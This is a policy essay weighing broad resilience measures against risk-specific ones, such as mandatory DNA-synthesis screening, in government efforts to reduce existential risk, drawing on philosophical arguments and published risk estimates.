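# Broad resilience or risk-specific measures: what advocates of existential-risk policy should ask of governments

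## What broad and risk-specific measures are

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human civilisation worldwide, whether or not humanity recovers. Existential risks are therefore one kind of global catastrophic risk. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity, for example, would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt.

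Writers set the lower threshold at different levels. Baum and Barrett, who founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, speak of "significant harm to global human civilization". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths as an example of catastrophic harm, a level that Covid-19 reached. Politicians use such language even more loosely. In the *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a yearly progress report, ministers write that biological risks pose "an existential threat to our way of life", a phrase about disruption that has little to do with extinction. An advocate and a minister can therefore agree to act on existential threats while having very different events in mind.

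Advocates can ask governments for two kinds of policy to reduce existential risks. A broad measure is meant to reduce many risks at once, including risks nobody has identified. A risk-specific measure, also called a targeted measure, is meant to reduce the risk from one named hazard. An advocate who has half an hour with a minister and can press only one request has to choose between them.

Advocates of broad measures might ask for a small unit at the centre of government that audits every department's plans for extreme risks. Its staff would read the plans, check that they have funding and trained people, run exercises and report the gaps. The unit's remit would not be limited to particular hazards, so it would cover a pandemic, a long national blackout or a failure of some technology not yet invented. This unit is hypothetical, but some real proposals resemble it. The Federation of American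 Scientists' *Global Risk* describes a US interagency task force that would assess the country's preparedness and then keep the plans updated and tested.

The risk-specific request might be for a law requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders. Laboratories routinely buy synthetic DNA made to a sequence they specify, and someone could use it to make a dangerous pathogen. Most screening systems compare the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, as The Scientist's *It's not safe to leave biosecurity to the honor system* explains. Suppliers can also check who the customer is. Britain has had official guidance on screening since October 2024, when the science and technology department (DSIT) set baseline expectations in its *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024). By August 2026 ministers were considering whether to put screening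 into law, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). Such a law would obstruct one route to one hazard, but would do nothing about an asteroid or an influenza strain that evolved on a farm.

### Scope and stage

People discussing this choice often conflate a measure's scope with its stage. Scope is whether the measure addresses a single hazard, a class of hazards or a condition behind many hazards. Stage is the point in the course of a catastrophe at which the measure takes effect.

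*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides defences against extinction into three layers. Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe starts. Response lowers the chance that a catastrophe, once started, becomes global. Resilience lowers the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. In the paper's example of terrorists releasing an engineered virus, prevention means keeping them from acquiring the virus, and response means detecting and containing the outbreak while it is still small. If containment fails, resilience depends on whether people in isolated, self-sufficient places survive and can rebuild. The virus causes extinction only if it gets through all three layers, so the paper calculates the probability of extinction by multiplying the probabilities of getting through each one.

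The same paper places measures on a spectrum from narrow to broad. Research on deflecting asteroids is at the narrow end. Restricting access to dangerous information is in the middle, because it hinders many malicious groups, whatever weapon they had in mind. At the broad end are measures against risk factors, which are conditions such as war or weak institutions that make many catastrophes more likely without being catastrophes themselves. A regional war, for example, may threaten nobody outside the region and still wreck the cooperation that governments would need in a pandemic. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history. A terrorist attack at one airport diverted aircraft to another, where the resulting congestion removed a safeguard: controllers could no longer keep taxiing and departing planes on separate routes, and two planes collided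 on the runway. In *Hazards with escalation potential*, a report from the UN's disaster-risk office and its partners, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) look for comparable drivers in how societies invest in infrastructure, political systems, military capacity and technology.

The confusion between scope and stage comes largely from the word "resilience". *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (Mentges, Halekotte and colleagues, 2023) cites a review that compared 251 definitions of it. The glossary's own definition, written for critical infrastructure such as power grids, is the ability of a system to deal with "unspecific and possibly unforeseen disruptive events". This makes resilience broad by definition, in contrast to risk management, which the glossary describes as concentrating on specific, foreseeable threats. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank,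 describes resilience as an insurance policy and includes under it making extreme events less likely, which is prevention in the three-layer scheme. The British government's progress report lists a new pandemic preparedness strategy under "Prevent" and says that its funding will strengthen "domestic resilience".

Crossing scope with stage gives nine combinations, and none of them is empty.

| Scope | Prevention | Response | Resilience |
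|---|---|---|---|
| One hazard | Screening DNA orders, against engineered pathogens | A stockpile of smallpox vaccine | Planning food supplies for a nuclear winter |
| A class of hazards | Laboratory safety rules covering all dangerous pathogens | The UK's Biothreats Radar, which tracks outbreaks in people, animals and plants | Self-sufficient shelters, against both pandemics and the loss of farmland |
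| A risk factor behind many hazards | Diplomacy and arms control that make great-power war less likely | The UK's National Situation Centre, which gathers data for ministers in any emergency | National reserves of food and fuel, against dependence on distant suppliers |

The vaccine stockpile is resilience in the ordinary sense, and it shows that such resilience can be entirely specific, since smallpox vaccine is no use against influenza. In the three-layer scheme, a stockpile belongs to response, because its purpose is to stop an outbreak from going global. Food planning for a nuclear winter, the cold and dark that could follow a large nuclear war, is a specific measure that counts as resilience in both senses. *Introducing the new Riesgos Catastróficos Globales team* gives it as the group's main topic for the Spanish-speaking world. Work to reduce great-power conflict, by contrast, is prevention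 and among the broadest policies.

The categories overlap in places, and Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors acknowledge that one activity may help at several stages. The labels "broad" and "risk-specific" also don't fit the middle row neatly. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announces a programme, backed by up to £300 million of government funding and company commitments, to use AI against biological threats. The programme is broader than a smallpox vaccine but narrower than a crisis centre that also handles floods and cyberattacks. The two requests to the minister are easier to place. The DNA law belongs in the top left cell, and the audit unit spans the whole bottom row, since weak institutions are a risk factor and sound plans help at every stage.

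A government organised along the bottom row is usually said to take an all-hazards approach. It plans around the capacities and consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or interrupted food supply, instead of writing a separate plan from scratch for each hazard. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute has argued for extending this approach to global catastrophes because, according to its summary, policy too often addresses one risk at a time.

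### The parts of risk governance

Many broad requests, including the one for an audit unit, are for better risk governance, meaning the offices, duties and procedures by which a government identifies risks, ranks them, assigns responsibility for them and monitors them. *Managing global catastrophic risks*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, lists several obstacles to doing this well: weak political incentives to think about the long term, and public administrations with a poor risk-management culture, missing technical expertise and failures of imagination.

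The starting point is a national risk assessment, a government's ranked list of the emergencies it plans for. Britain publishes a version as the National Risk Register, where biological risks regularly rank at the top. A hazard missing from the list can easily have no plan, no budget and no official responsible for it.

A lead department is the ministry answerable for a given risk. Britain's biological security strategy assigns departments to each of its 15 outcomes. The Home Office, for example, is responsible for the border, and the Ministry of Defence for microbial forensics (tracing where a pathogen came from). Some outcomes are shared between several departments, and these are the most likely to be neglected. For instance, the health, environment and foreign affairs departments share responsibility for limiting the spread of infectious disease.

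Central coordination exists to catch problems. In Britain, the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister and the cabinet, leads on governance for the biological strategy and on exercises such as Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in the country's history. Coordination is different from independent audit, in which someone with no stake in the answer checks whether the plans would work. The government may well be right in its July 2026 report that it is on track to deliver all its medium-term commitments by 2028, but this is its own assessment.

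None of these broad measures replaces risk-specific ones. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors recommend regular horizon scanning, the systematic search for new threats, partly because it lets governments develop targeted prevention once they have found one. An audit unit could hold a department to a promise about DNA screening. Asking for broad measures is therefore partly a better way to get specific ones, and much of its value depends on whether those specific measures follow.

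### A wider contrast with a similar name

The choice between broad and risk-specific measures is easy to confuse with the philosopher Nick Beckstead's distinction between broad and targeted ways of influencing the long-term future. EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* reports that broad interventions in his sense rely on unforeseeable benefits that spread outwards. His examples include becoming a teacher and defending science against political and religious threats, and others in the debate add economic growth. He argues for such interventions by pointing to how little people in earlier centuries could have foreseen.

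Improving schools may make extinction less likely in many ways, but few people would call a government's education budget existential-risk policy. The advocate's choice is narrower, because both requests to the minister are explicitly meant to reduce catastrophic risk. By Beckstead's standard, even the audit unit is fairly targeted.

The EA Forum entry usefully distinguishes the number of causal paths by which an intervention could work from the number of causal steps along each path. The audit unit has many paths, one for each hazard that a department plans for. Each path is long, because an auditor must find a gap, a department must close it, and the gap must be one that would have mattered. The DNA law has one main path and few steps. Breadth (many paths) and indirectness (many steps) tend to go together, but an objection to one is not automatically an objection to the other.

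### Who asks for what, and how to judge a request

Global Shield, an advocacy organisation, presses for all-hazards policy, starting with the United States and Australia. Open Philanthropy recommended $2.32 million for it over two years. Single-issue campaigns ask for measures against one hazard. *Taking control* (2023) called for worldwide limits on the computing power used to build AI, and GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* appealed to US legislators in 2026 for rules on DNA orders. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience asks for both kinds of measure, and one of its staff told a UK parliamentary committee that it has separate policy teams for biosecurity, AI and risk management.

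Any of these requests has to pass through a chain before it reduces any risk. The government must adopt the measure. Officials must then deliver it and keep delivering it after ministers and budgets change. And the measure, once delivered, must actually lower the risk. The expected benefit of asking is roughly

*a* × *d* × *r*,

where *a* is how much the advocacy raises the chance of adoption, *d* is the chance that an adopted measure is delivered and lasts, and *r* is the risk it removes if so. Take invented numbers: advocacy that adds ten percentage points to the chance of adoption, an even chance of lasting delivery, and a measure that would cut a given risk by a fifth. The expected cut is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2, or one per cent of that risk. Tractability, the risk reduction that a given amount of advocacy can be expected to bring about, is this product set against the effort spent. Salience,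 the attention that voters and politicians pay to an issue, matters mainly through *a*, though it can also help a programme to survive a budget round.

DNA screening in the United States has political momentum but has been only partly adopted. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the momentum to bipartisan concern about national security, industry support for binding rules and a number of biosecurity incidents, and lists gridlock in Congress among the obstacles. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national screening policy, 15 months after the deadline in the president's order. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2026), the policy requires recipients of federal money for life-science research to buy from certified suppliers, but does not cover privately funded laboratories.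 Bills that could close this gap are before both chambers of Congress.

The policy may also not be carried out as planned. It takes full effect only in October 2027, a later administration can revise it, and the standards agency is required to test the screening systems only "subject to the availability of funding".

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, Monrad and colleagues (2026) set separate targets for 2030: more than 80 per cent of providers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even if both targets were met, a determined buyer would need only one supplier that does not screen, so a further target is that outsiders should not be able to tell which suppliers might let an order through. According to The Scientist's article, AI tools can also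 redesign a sequence so that it keeps its dangerous function but no longer resembles anything in the database. Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, cite a UK analysis that puts the overall return at about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, though any such figure depends heavily on how likely its makers think an attack is.

Each step is different for the audit unit. Adoption may be easier, since the unit costs little and puts no burden on an industry. Delivery is fragile because a new prime minister can quickly dissolve a small central unit, or keep it and stop reading its reports. The effect, if any, is spread over many hazards, including some that no campaign has named. But exercises can show only that a plan works against the scenario tested, and nobody has an equivalent of the 90 per cent target for a unit that looks for gaps in other people's plans.

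## Philosophical arguments for each approach

Nobody knows how much risk an audit unit would remove, and estimates for most risk-specific measures are little better than guesses. Philosophers and risk researchers have therefore tried to settle the choice by asking more generally which kind of measure is likely to do more when people understand so little about future catastrophes. Their arguments mostly concern *r*, the risk that a measure removes once a government has adopted and delivered it, and barely address whether a government would adopt the measure or keep it.

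### What someone could have done in 1500 or 1800

The best-known argument for broad measures is historical. In *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, Tomasik (2013) imagines an altruist in 1800 who wants to do as much good as possible for later centuries. Knowing almost nothing of modern economics, physics or biology, he would almost certainly choose the wrong specific issue, but he might still have guessed correctly that peace, wisdom and cooperative institutions would matter. The EA Forum entry that quotes Tomasik also quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen, who gives a similar example from England in 1500. Someone there who wanted to save humanity from destruction would have spent his life studying the Devil and the Apocalypse, when he would have done more good by working, investing or making scientific discoveries.

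The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People in earlier centuries who tried to pick out the specific threats of later ones would have picked wrongly.
2. They could have helped anyway, by promoting peace, good institutions or knowledge.
3. People today are in much the same position.
4. So people today should favour broad measures.

The first premise has good support. In an 80,000 Hours interview, the historian Tom Moynihan says that until the 18th century almost nobody could imagine humanity disappearing through an act of nature. People assumed that whatever can happen will happen again and again, which ruled out a permanent end.

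Foresight improved later. *AI Doomerism in 1879* reproduces a passage by the novelist George Eliot in which the narrator has a "fearful vision" of humanity evolving machinery that throws it "fatally out of work". The worry looks shrewd now, but nobody in 1879 could have done anything specific about it.

Nick Beckstead's version of the argument involves the same difficulty. He imagines someone in 1500 who reads a novel that describes a telephone. This person knows what to aim for but still can't draft a useful design, and does better to help in a general way, for instance by teaching. The example comes from a chapter on tiny probabilities of enormous values in Beckstead's doctoral thesis (2013), not from work on risk policy, and it concerns a benefit, which can wait. People in 1500 can leave the telephone for later generations to invent, but an extinction risk left to later generations may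 prevent them from existing. In a talk that Tomasik summarises, Beckstead said that sometimes only the people alive now can work on a problem, though he thought this less clearly true of risks from future technology.

The third premise is the weak one, because a law on DNA screening does not require a correct guess about the year 2300. Companies already sell synthetic DNA and screening systems already exist, so advocates today can say what to regulate and how. Tomasik himself doubts only guesses "more than a few decades out", and he accepts that a correct specific guess would give a great deal of leverage.

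The second premise is also weaker than it looks, because the three writers recommend different things. Branwen recommends that the man in 1500 contribute to economic growth and science. Tomasik leaves growth and technology off his list because they may hasten dangers as well as safeguards. Scientific progress has led to nuclear weapons as well as vaccines, which gives his view some support. Beckstead conceded in the same talk that broad approaches are more likely to strengthen bad things as well as good ones.

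The historical argument still holds for threats that are fifty or a hundred years away, where it supports building institutions that stay useful even as the list of hazards changes. It doesn't show that a government should choose an audit unit over a DNA law this year.

### Risks that nobody has identified

In 1973 the philosopher J. J. C. Smart asked whether Jeremy Bentham or Karl Marx could have foreseen the atom bomb. His question leads to an argument for broad resilience. A risk-specific measure has to be designed for a hazard that someone has identified, but there are possible catastrophes that nobody has yet described. Only measures that aren't tied to a particular hazard can reduce the risk from these, so advocates who ask only for risk-specific measures leave that risk unaddressed.

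Specific measures can help against unknown hazards too. For example, a laboratory that a government equips to track influenza can detect a new virus. Horizon scanning can also identify a previously unknown hazard, which a specific measure can then address.

A more serious difficulty is that a measure designed for no particular hazard can still fail against the next one. Reserves of food and fuel would help in many emergencies, but would do nothing if a physics experiment went catastrophically wrong. There is also a selection effect, because an unforeseen hazard that threatened human survival would probably be one that ordinary crisis capacities could not handle. A measure's performance in familiar emergencies may therefore be a poor guide to how it would perform against such a hazard.

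Tomasik suggests using the considerations found so far to estimate which way undiscovered ones will point. He describes a boy, Andrew, who keeps learning facts relevant to whether he should give blood. Five successive discoveries score 3, −5, −2, 10 and −1 for how strongly they favour donating. Their average is 1, with a standard error of 2.6, so Andrew can hardly tell whether the next discovery will count for or against donating. If he were deciding whether to start fights with strangers, nearly every discovery would count against it, and he could expect the next one to do the same.

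Food reserves would help after a nuclear war, a large volcanic eruption or a collapse in trade, and rarely do harm, so they would probably also help in some emergency that nobody has foreseen. The effects of AI-assisted surveillance are more mixed, even in theory. It might catch a group engineering a pandemic, but Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) point out in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* that it could also serve a totalitarian regime, or unsettle nuclear deterrence by revealing where weapons are hidden. Tomasik reports Magnus Vinding's objection that future discoveries may depend on one another in complicated ways and may even overturn the values behind the scores. The possible change in values matters less here, since a minister who wants people to survive is unlikely to change her mind about that, but the objection about how discoveries depend on one another still applies.

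The unknown-risk argument still holds, but it shows only that some effort should go to measures not tied to any particular hazard. How much effort depends partly on what share of the total risk is unidentified, and the argument provides no estimate of that share.

### Vulnerability and exposure

Liu and colleagues, who approach the subject from law and disaster studies, object to a habit among researchers of treating existential risk as a list of hazards. They write existential risk as a product:

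risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

A hazard is an external source of danger. Vulnerability is a weakness in human systems that makes people more likely to succumb to it, and exposure is the extent to which the two meet. An earthquake, for example, becomes a disaster only if buildings or institutions that it can bring down stand in an earthquake zone.

One classification groups vulnerabilities by how they arise. Some come with being human, such as the need for food and air. Others exist because nobody has acted, such as the lack of a deployed system for deflecting asteroids. Others are by-products of what people have built, such as centralised power grids that a solar storm could knock out. A few are deliberate. The United States keeps missiles ready to launch on warning, accepting a higher chance of accidental war in exchange for a more credible threat. Law and policy can do little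 about the first kind of vulnerability, but they become more useful with each later kind.

One argument for looking beyond hazards is that societies can collapse slowly, as several weaknesses interact with shocks that would not be catastrophic alone. On this view, work on hazards alone misses these "boring apocalypses". It may even increase the danger, because a simple technical fix such as faster vaccine production lets politicians claim to have acted and avoid costlier reforms.

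Cremer and Kemp (2024) make a similar point against the philosopher Toby Ord in *Democratising Risk*. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord separates risks that could destroy humanity's potential directly from risk factors, and gives priority to the direct risks. Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone understands societies well enough to make this distinction. Even a moderate volcanic eruption could have catastrophic effects if it struck near critical infrastructure. In their view, researchers should ask how much a hazard raises the overall likelihood of extinction, given the state of the world it strikes, rather than whether it could kill everyone.

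This is hard to dispute as a description of how disasters happen, but the formula itself favours neither broad nor specific measures, because halving any one factor halves the product. Reducing vulnerability has an advantage only where several hazards share it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three hazards contribute 6, 3 and 1 chances in a thousand of catastrophe. Cutting a vulnerability common to all three by a tenth would remove one chance in a thousand, while halving the largest hazard would remove three. The broad measure would have to cut the common vulnerability by more than 30 per cent to do better.

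Many of the vulnerabilities that Liu and colleagues list apply to only one hazard. Building an asteroid defence or changing the rules for launching missiles, for example, would ordinarily count as a risk-specific measure. They also concede that for a small set of extreme hazards, such as a physics accident that made Earth's surroundings uninhabitable, work on vulnerability and exposure is almost irrelevant, and governments can only deal with the hazard itself. Researchers disagree about whether a hostile AI system belongs in that set.

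Cremer and Kemp don't propose a purely broad programme either. They want people to keep studying hazards, and they complain that the field has dismissed bans and moratoriums on dangerous technologies without a proper argument. They cite the 1976 convention against the hostile use of weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research in that area, as evidence that such restraint is possible. Bans of this sort are highly targeted. Their argument holds as a correction to how people assess risk, but an advocate could accept all of it and still ask the minister for the DNA law.

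### Shared drivers and shared remedies

In *A new "all-hazards" approach for reducing multiple catastrophic threats*, Rumtin Sepasspour (2023) makes the case closest to what advocates of all-hazards policy ask for. Sepasspour argues that nuclear weapons, pandemics, advanced technologies and other threats have common drivers, among them geopolitical competition, economic growth and technological advance. Governments also face similar problems when they deal with each threat. Policy that takes one threat at a time therefore misses chances to reduce several together. Arnscheidt and colleagues (2025) similarly describe drivers of catastrophe that arise within a single global system of trade, travel and information, although researchers often study them in isolation.

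These are two arguments, and the one about drivers is weaker. Advocates may be unable to change a driver even if it is common to every threat. No minister will agree to reduce economic growth to lower the risk of extinction, and great powers won't stop competing when advocates ask them to. Some work on drivers, such as arms control, is feasible, but it tends to concern one kind of weapon.

The argument about remedies is stronger, and it is mainly about cost. Suppose that plans for a pandemic, a nuclear winter and a long blackout each need a crisis centre costing 10 units and specialised equipment costing 5. Three separate programmes would cost 45 units, but sharing one crisis centre would reduce the total to 25. A government that plans for each hazard separately may never notice this saving. In the August 2024 newsletter of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Sepasspour and Courtney Tee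 describe risk governance as "slow, and at times boring work" that could decide whether people survive. Much of that work consists of finding overlaps like this one.

In the example, though, specialised equipment accounts for 15 of the 25 units. A crisis centre can distribute a vaccine only if somebody has developed it. Stauffer and colleagues give a reason to think that the specialised part is larger for extreme risks than for ordinary ones. Of 302 hazards in an international catalogue, they identify 10 that could escalate into a global catastrophe, and these can bypass the response systems that countries have set up. A capacity that works very well for the other 292 may be of little use against these 10. Sepasspour's argument holds for the part of the work that hazards have in common. The size of that part for the most dangerous hazards is a technical question, and it probably differs from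 one hazard to the next.

### Identifiable technologies

Ord accepts that people in 1500 or 1800 could have done little against specific threats, but denies that this tells us much about the present. According to the EA Forum entry, he argues that most existential risk today is human-made and comes from technologies that have existed only since about the mid-20th century. People in earlier centuries faced mainly natural risks, which were small and beyond their influence. People today can identify the technologies that endanger them, so work on those technologies should accomplish much more than similar efforts would have in the past.

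Even critics of such estimates report a wide gap between natural and human-made risk. Cremer and Kemp cite best guesses of no more than 0.05 per cent per century for extinction from natural hazards, while Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from all causes over the next century at one in six. Cremer and Kemp distrust Ord's estimate, but human-made risk would still be larger than natural risk even if the true figure were much lower.

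Still, the list of dangerous technologies can change quickly. Two chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs less than seven years later. Even a careful list of human-made threats drawn up in 1937 would have missed the most important one. Ord's reply shows that today's list covers much of the risk, but not that it will still do so in 2040.

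Advocates who name a technology as a risk must also decide which policy to ask for. Cremer and Kemp observe that leading texts treat AI as a single hazard, although it could cause harm in many ways, each resting on different assumptions. They also criticise Ord's book for recommending research into aligned AI (systems whose goals match those of people) over delay or democratic control of the technology. Someone who thinks that AI is the largest risk could reasonably support any of these policies, some of which conflict. The choice is clearer for DNA synthesis, because the law would obstruct a known step on a known route to harm. Ord's reply is therefore strongest where people understand the mechanism well enough to say what a law should require. Where they know only that a technology is dangerous, advocates are partly in the same position as George Eliot in 1879.

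### The money already spent

Ord's other reply, also reported in the EA Forum entry, is that broad interventions receive tens of thousands of pounds for every pound that goes to narrow ones. He concludes that people who disagree moderately about the merits of the two should still favour narrow work, because it is so much more neglected.

The argument for narrow work depends on diminishing returns. A common assumption is that progress on a problem grows with the logarithm of the money spent on it, so the value of an extra pound is proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is the amount others are already spending. If broad work receives 20,000 times as much money as narrow work, it would have to be inherently 20,000 times more productive for an extra pound to do as much good there, and few people believe that it is. The conclusion would hold even if the assumed curve were wrong by a wide margin.

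The difficulty is what counts as broad. A ratio that large is possible only if the total includes things like education, scientific research and economic development. Beckstead had these sorts of interventions in mind when he argued, in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013), that reducing existential risk is only one of a much larger class of actions that could affect humanity's long-term potential. Ord's point is strong for someone choosing between that larger class and work on particular risks.

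The advocate in the minister's office, however, is proposing an audit unit for extreme risks, not a larger education budget. Such a unit would employ a few dozen people at most, and many governments have nothing like it. In *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, Rhodes and Kemp (2024) mapped international governance across hazards and vulnerabilities, and found more gaps than policy for both unknown risks and catastrophic uses of AI. Government work on unknown risks is thus neglected in the same way as work on many specific ones.

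The funding argument therefore fails as an argument against better governance of extreme risks, but it still has some force against broad requests that resemble what governments already pay for. Advocates may describe an extra hospital wing or a larger fleet of rescue helicopters as resilience against catastrophe, but either would add to a budget that is already large, so Ord's arithmetic applies to it.

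### When a failure is final

Governments usually learn to manage a danger after it has done harm, as when shipwrecks lead to new safety rules. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that this method is useless against existential risks, since nobody would be left to apply the lesson after an extinction. He concluded that people must foresee such threats, take decisive preventive action and accept the cost. He added that institutions that grew out of experience with other kinds of risk may not be reliable for existential risks.

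Advocates of specific measures often rely on this argument, but it directly supports acting early, which an audit unit also does when it finds a missing plan before an emergency. It supports specific measures indirectly, because stopping a catastrophe at the first attempt generally requires knowing how it would start.

Fourteen years before Bostrom, the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended almost the opposite position. *Searching for Safety* (1988) contrasts anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, which means coping with dangers once they have appeared and learning from them. Wildavsky thought modern governments relied far too much on anticipation. He argued that most predicted dangers never arrive, so a society that guards against all of them spends resources it will need for the ones that do. He also argued that the things cautious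 regulators would forbid often make people safer overall. A vaccine, for example, harms a few people but protects many more. Wealth, knowledge and flexible organisation, by contrast, are useful against almost any danger. Wildavsky accepted anticipation where a danger is probable and people know what to do about it, but he considered such cases fairly uncommon.

In the debate over nuclear power, the philosopher Robert Goodin had already objected that trial and error is acceptable only if there is good reason to think the errors will be small. Wildavsky answered that people who forbid every risky trial never find out which ones are dangerous, and that many small, separate trials keep the errors small.

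This answer fails when one error could cause human extinction, because wealth and flexible organisation help only if someone survives to use them. If humanity undertakes a hundred ventures, each with a one per cent chance of causing extinction, its chance of surviving them all is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. In Wildavsky's cases, an early failure would teach people to make later ventures safer. Here, the first failure ends the series, and each success before it encourages people to think that the danger was exaggerated.

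He is right, however, that few catastrophes go directly from a safe state to extinction. In the three-layer scheme, a virus has to get past prevention and response before resilience becomes the last defence. He is also right that trial and error can work at those outer layers, because governments can learn by investigating outbreaks that were contained and accidents that stopped short of disaster. This doesn't work for hazards that give no warning, and the argument for specific measures is strongest for those hazards.

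Wildavsky was also right that anticipation has drawbacks, and these may well be greater where the stakes are extinction. Cremer and Kemp warn that fear of extinction could justify almost any emergency power. Their example is the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and whose provisions still broadly underpin its surveillance network. Bostrom himself has argued that some future technologies might call for surveillance and policing everywhere, and Cremer and Kemp reply that an authoritarian state could take over such a system. A finality argument with no further limits would justify that kind of measure against a speculative threat. The argument is much safer when used to support measures that do little harm if the threat turns out to be imaginary, such as DNA screening. If nobody ever tries to order a dangerous sequence, screening will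 have wasted some money and a little laboratory time.

Wildavsky's contrast between anticipation and resilience matches the advocate's choice between risk-specific and broad measures less closely than his terms suggest. Most broad requests to governments, including risk registers, exercises and audits, are anticipation by his definition. Very few advocates ask ministers for resilience in his full sense, which would mean leaving more dangers alone until they appear.

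### General and specified resilience

Ecologists' distinction between specified and general resilience fits the choice better. *Resilience Thinking* (Folke et al., 2010) describes specified resilience as the resilience of a particular part of a system to a particular disturbance, such as a crop's resistance to drought. General resilience is the capacity to absorb disturbances of all kinds, including new ones. It depends on things like diversity, spare reserves and a modular structure, in which one part can fail without causing the others to fail. Folke and colleagues warn that a manager who concentrates on specified resilience may make the system less resilient in other ways.

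*Highly Optimized Tolerance* (2000), by the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle, shows how this can happen, using a model of a forest on a grid where sparks start fires that spread between neighbouring trees. A planner who knows where sparks usually fall can place firebreaks to protect as much timber as possible. The breaks go mostly where sparks are common, leaving large unbroken stands of trees where they are rare. The forest then loses little timber to the usual sparks. But when the pattern changes and a spark lands in one of the large stands, far more burns than in a less carefully designed forest.

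The existential-risk literature includes an example of how a measure against one hazard could make several others worse. Some scientists have proposed spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to mask global warming. Cremer and Kemp note that a nuclear war, a solar storm or a large eruption could disable the spraying system for a long time. The masked warming would then arrive quickly, on top of the first disaster.

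This finding is more awkward for advocates of specific measures than the historical argument, because it applies even when they have identified the right threat. But a specific measure weakens other defences only if it draws on a resource they need or makes society depend on something that another disaster could break. Protecting one part of the forest meets the first condition, because it uses up land that could have held a firebreak elsewhere. The spraying system meets the second, because the whole climate comes to depend on one device. A health ministry that moved all its epidemic staff to a single disease would also meet the first. A law requiring the screening of DNA orders meets neither to any serious degree, since suppliers bear much of the cost and a failure of the screening system would leave the world roughly where it was before the law.

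General resilience can also have drawbacks. Reserves go unused in most years, and the barriers that make a system modular also slow trade and the exchange of help. The ecologists' examples are mostly lakes, forests and farming regions, where a system that collapses can sometimes recover or draw on its surroundings. Humanity as a whole has no surroundings to draw on, so even a small loss of specified resilience to the one hazard from which it might never recover may outweigh a considerable gain in general resilience.

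## Risk estimates and calculations

The case for giving up some protection against one hazard in return for more general resilience depends on that hazard's share of the total risk. Advocates can concentrate on a single technology and lose little if it is responsible for most of the risk, but if the risk comes from a dozen sources, a measure against any one of them can remove only a small part. Philosophers, forecasters and expert panels have all estimated the risk from individual hazards, and for some hazards their estimates differ by a factor of several hundred.

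### How concentrated the risk is

Ord's 2020 estimates are still the most quoted. He put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six, and also estimated the risk from each source. He gave 1 in 10 for AI whose goals conflict with people's, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and another 1 in 30 for human-made risks that nobody has yet foreseen. He gave 1 in 50 for other human-made risks taken together, including dystopian government and nanotechnology, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. The separate figures add up to about 19 per cent, more than one in six, partly because Ord estimated each one assuming that no other catastrophe comes first.

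These estimates are one person's considered judgements, and Ord wrote that each could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* objects that even this range is surprisingly narrow, given that people may reasonably be unsure of the order of magnitude. It adds that the unforeseen and "other" categories together come to more than 5 per cent, over fifty times Ord's figure for nuclear war, and that the obvious ways to reduce them are broad ones, such as better decision-making in institutions. Ord's numbers therefore support broad work more strongly than his philosophical replies do.

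Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute collected estimates from 169 people in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They included experts on particular hazards and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on questions that resolve within about two years. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their estimates. Forecasts about 2100 cannot be checked soon enough to reward accuracy, so for the distant questions the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will forecast.

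The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that a catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and a 6 per cent chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 per cent and 1 per cent. Rose Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, compares the superforecasters' figures for separate hazards with Ord's. In the table below, a dash marks a hazard without a separate figure.

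| Hazard | Ord: existential catastrophe in 100 years | Experts: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: more than 10% of people killed, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% | 4% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | – | 0.0018% | 1% |
| Other natural hazards | 0.01% | – | 0.0043% | 0.05% |
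| Unforeseen human-made risks | 3.3% | – | – | – |
| Other human-made risks | 2% | – | – | – |
| Climate and other environmental damage | 0.2% | – | – | – |
| Total, as stated | about 17% | 6% | 1% | 9.05% |

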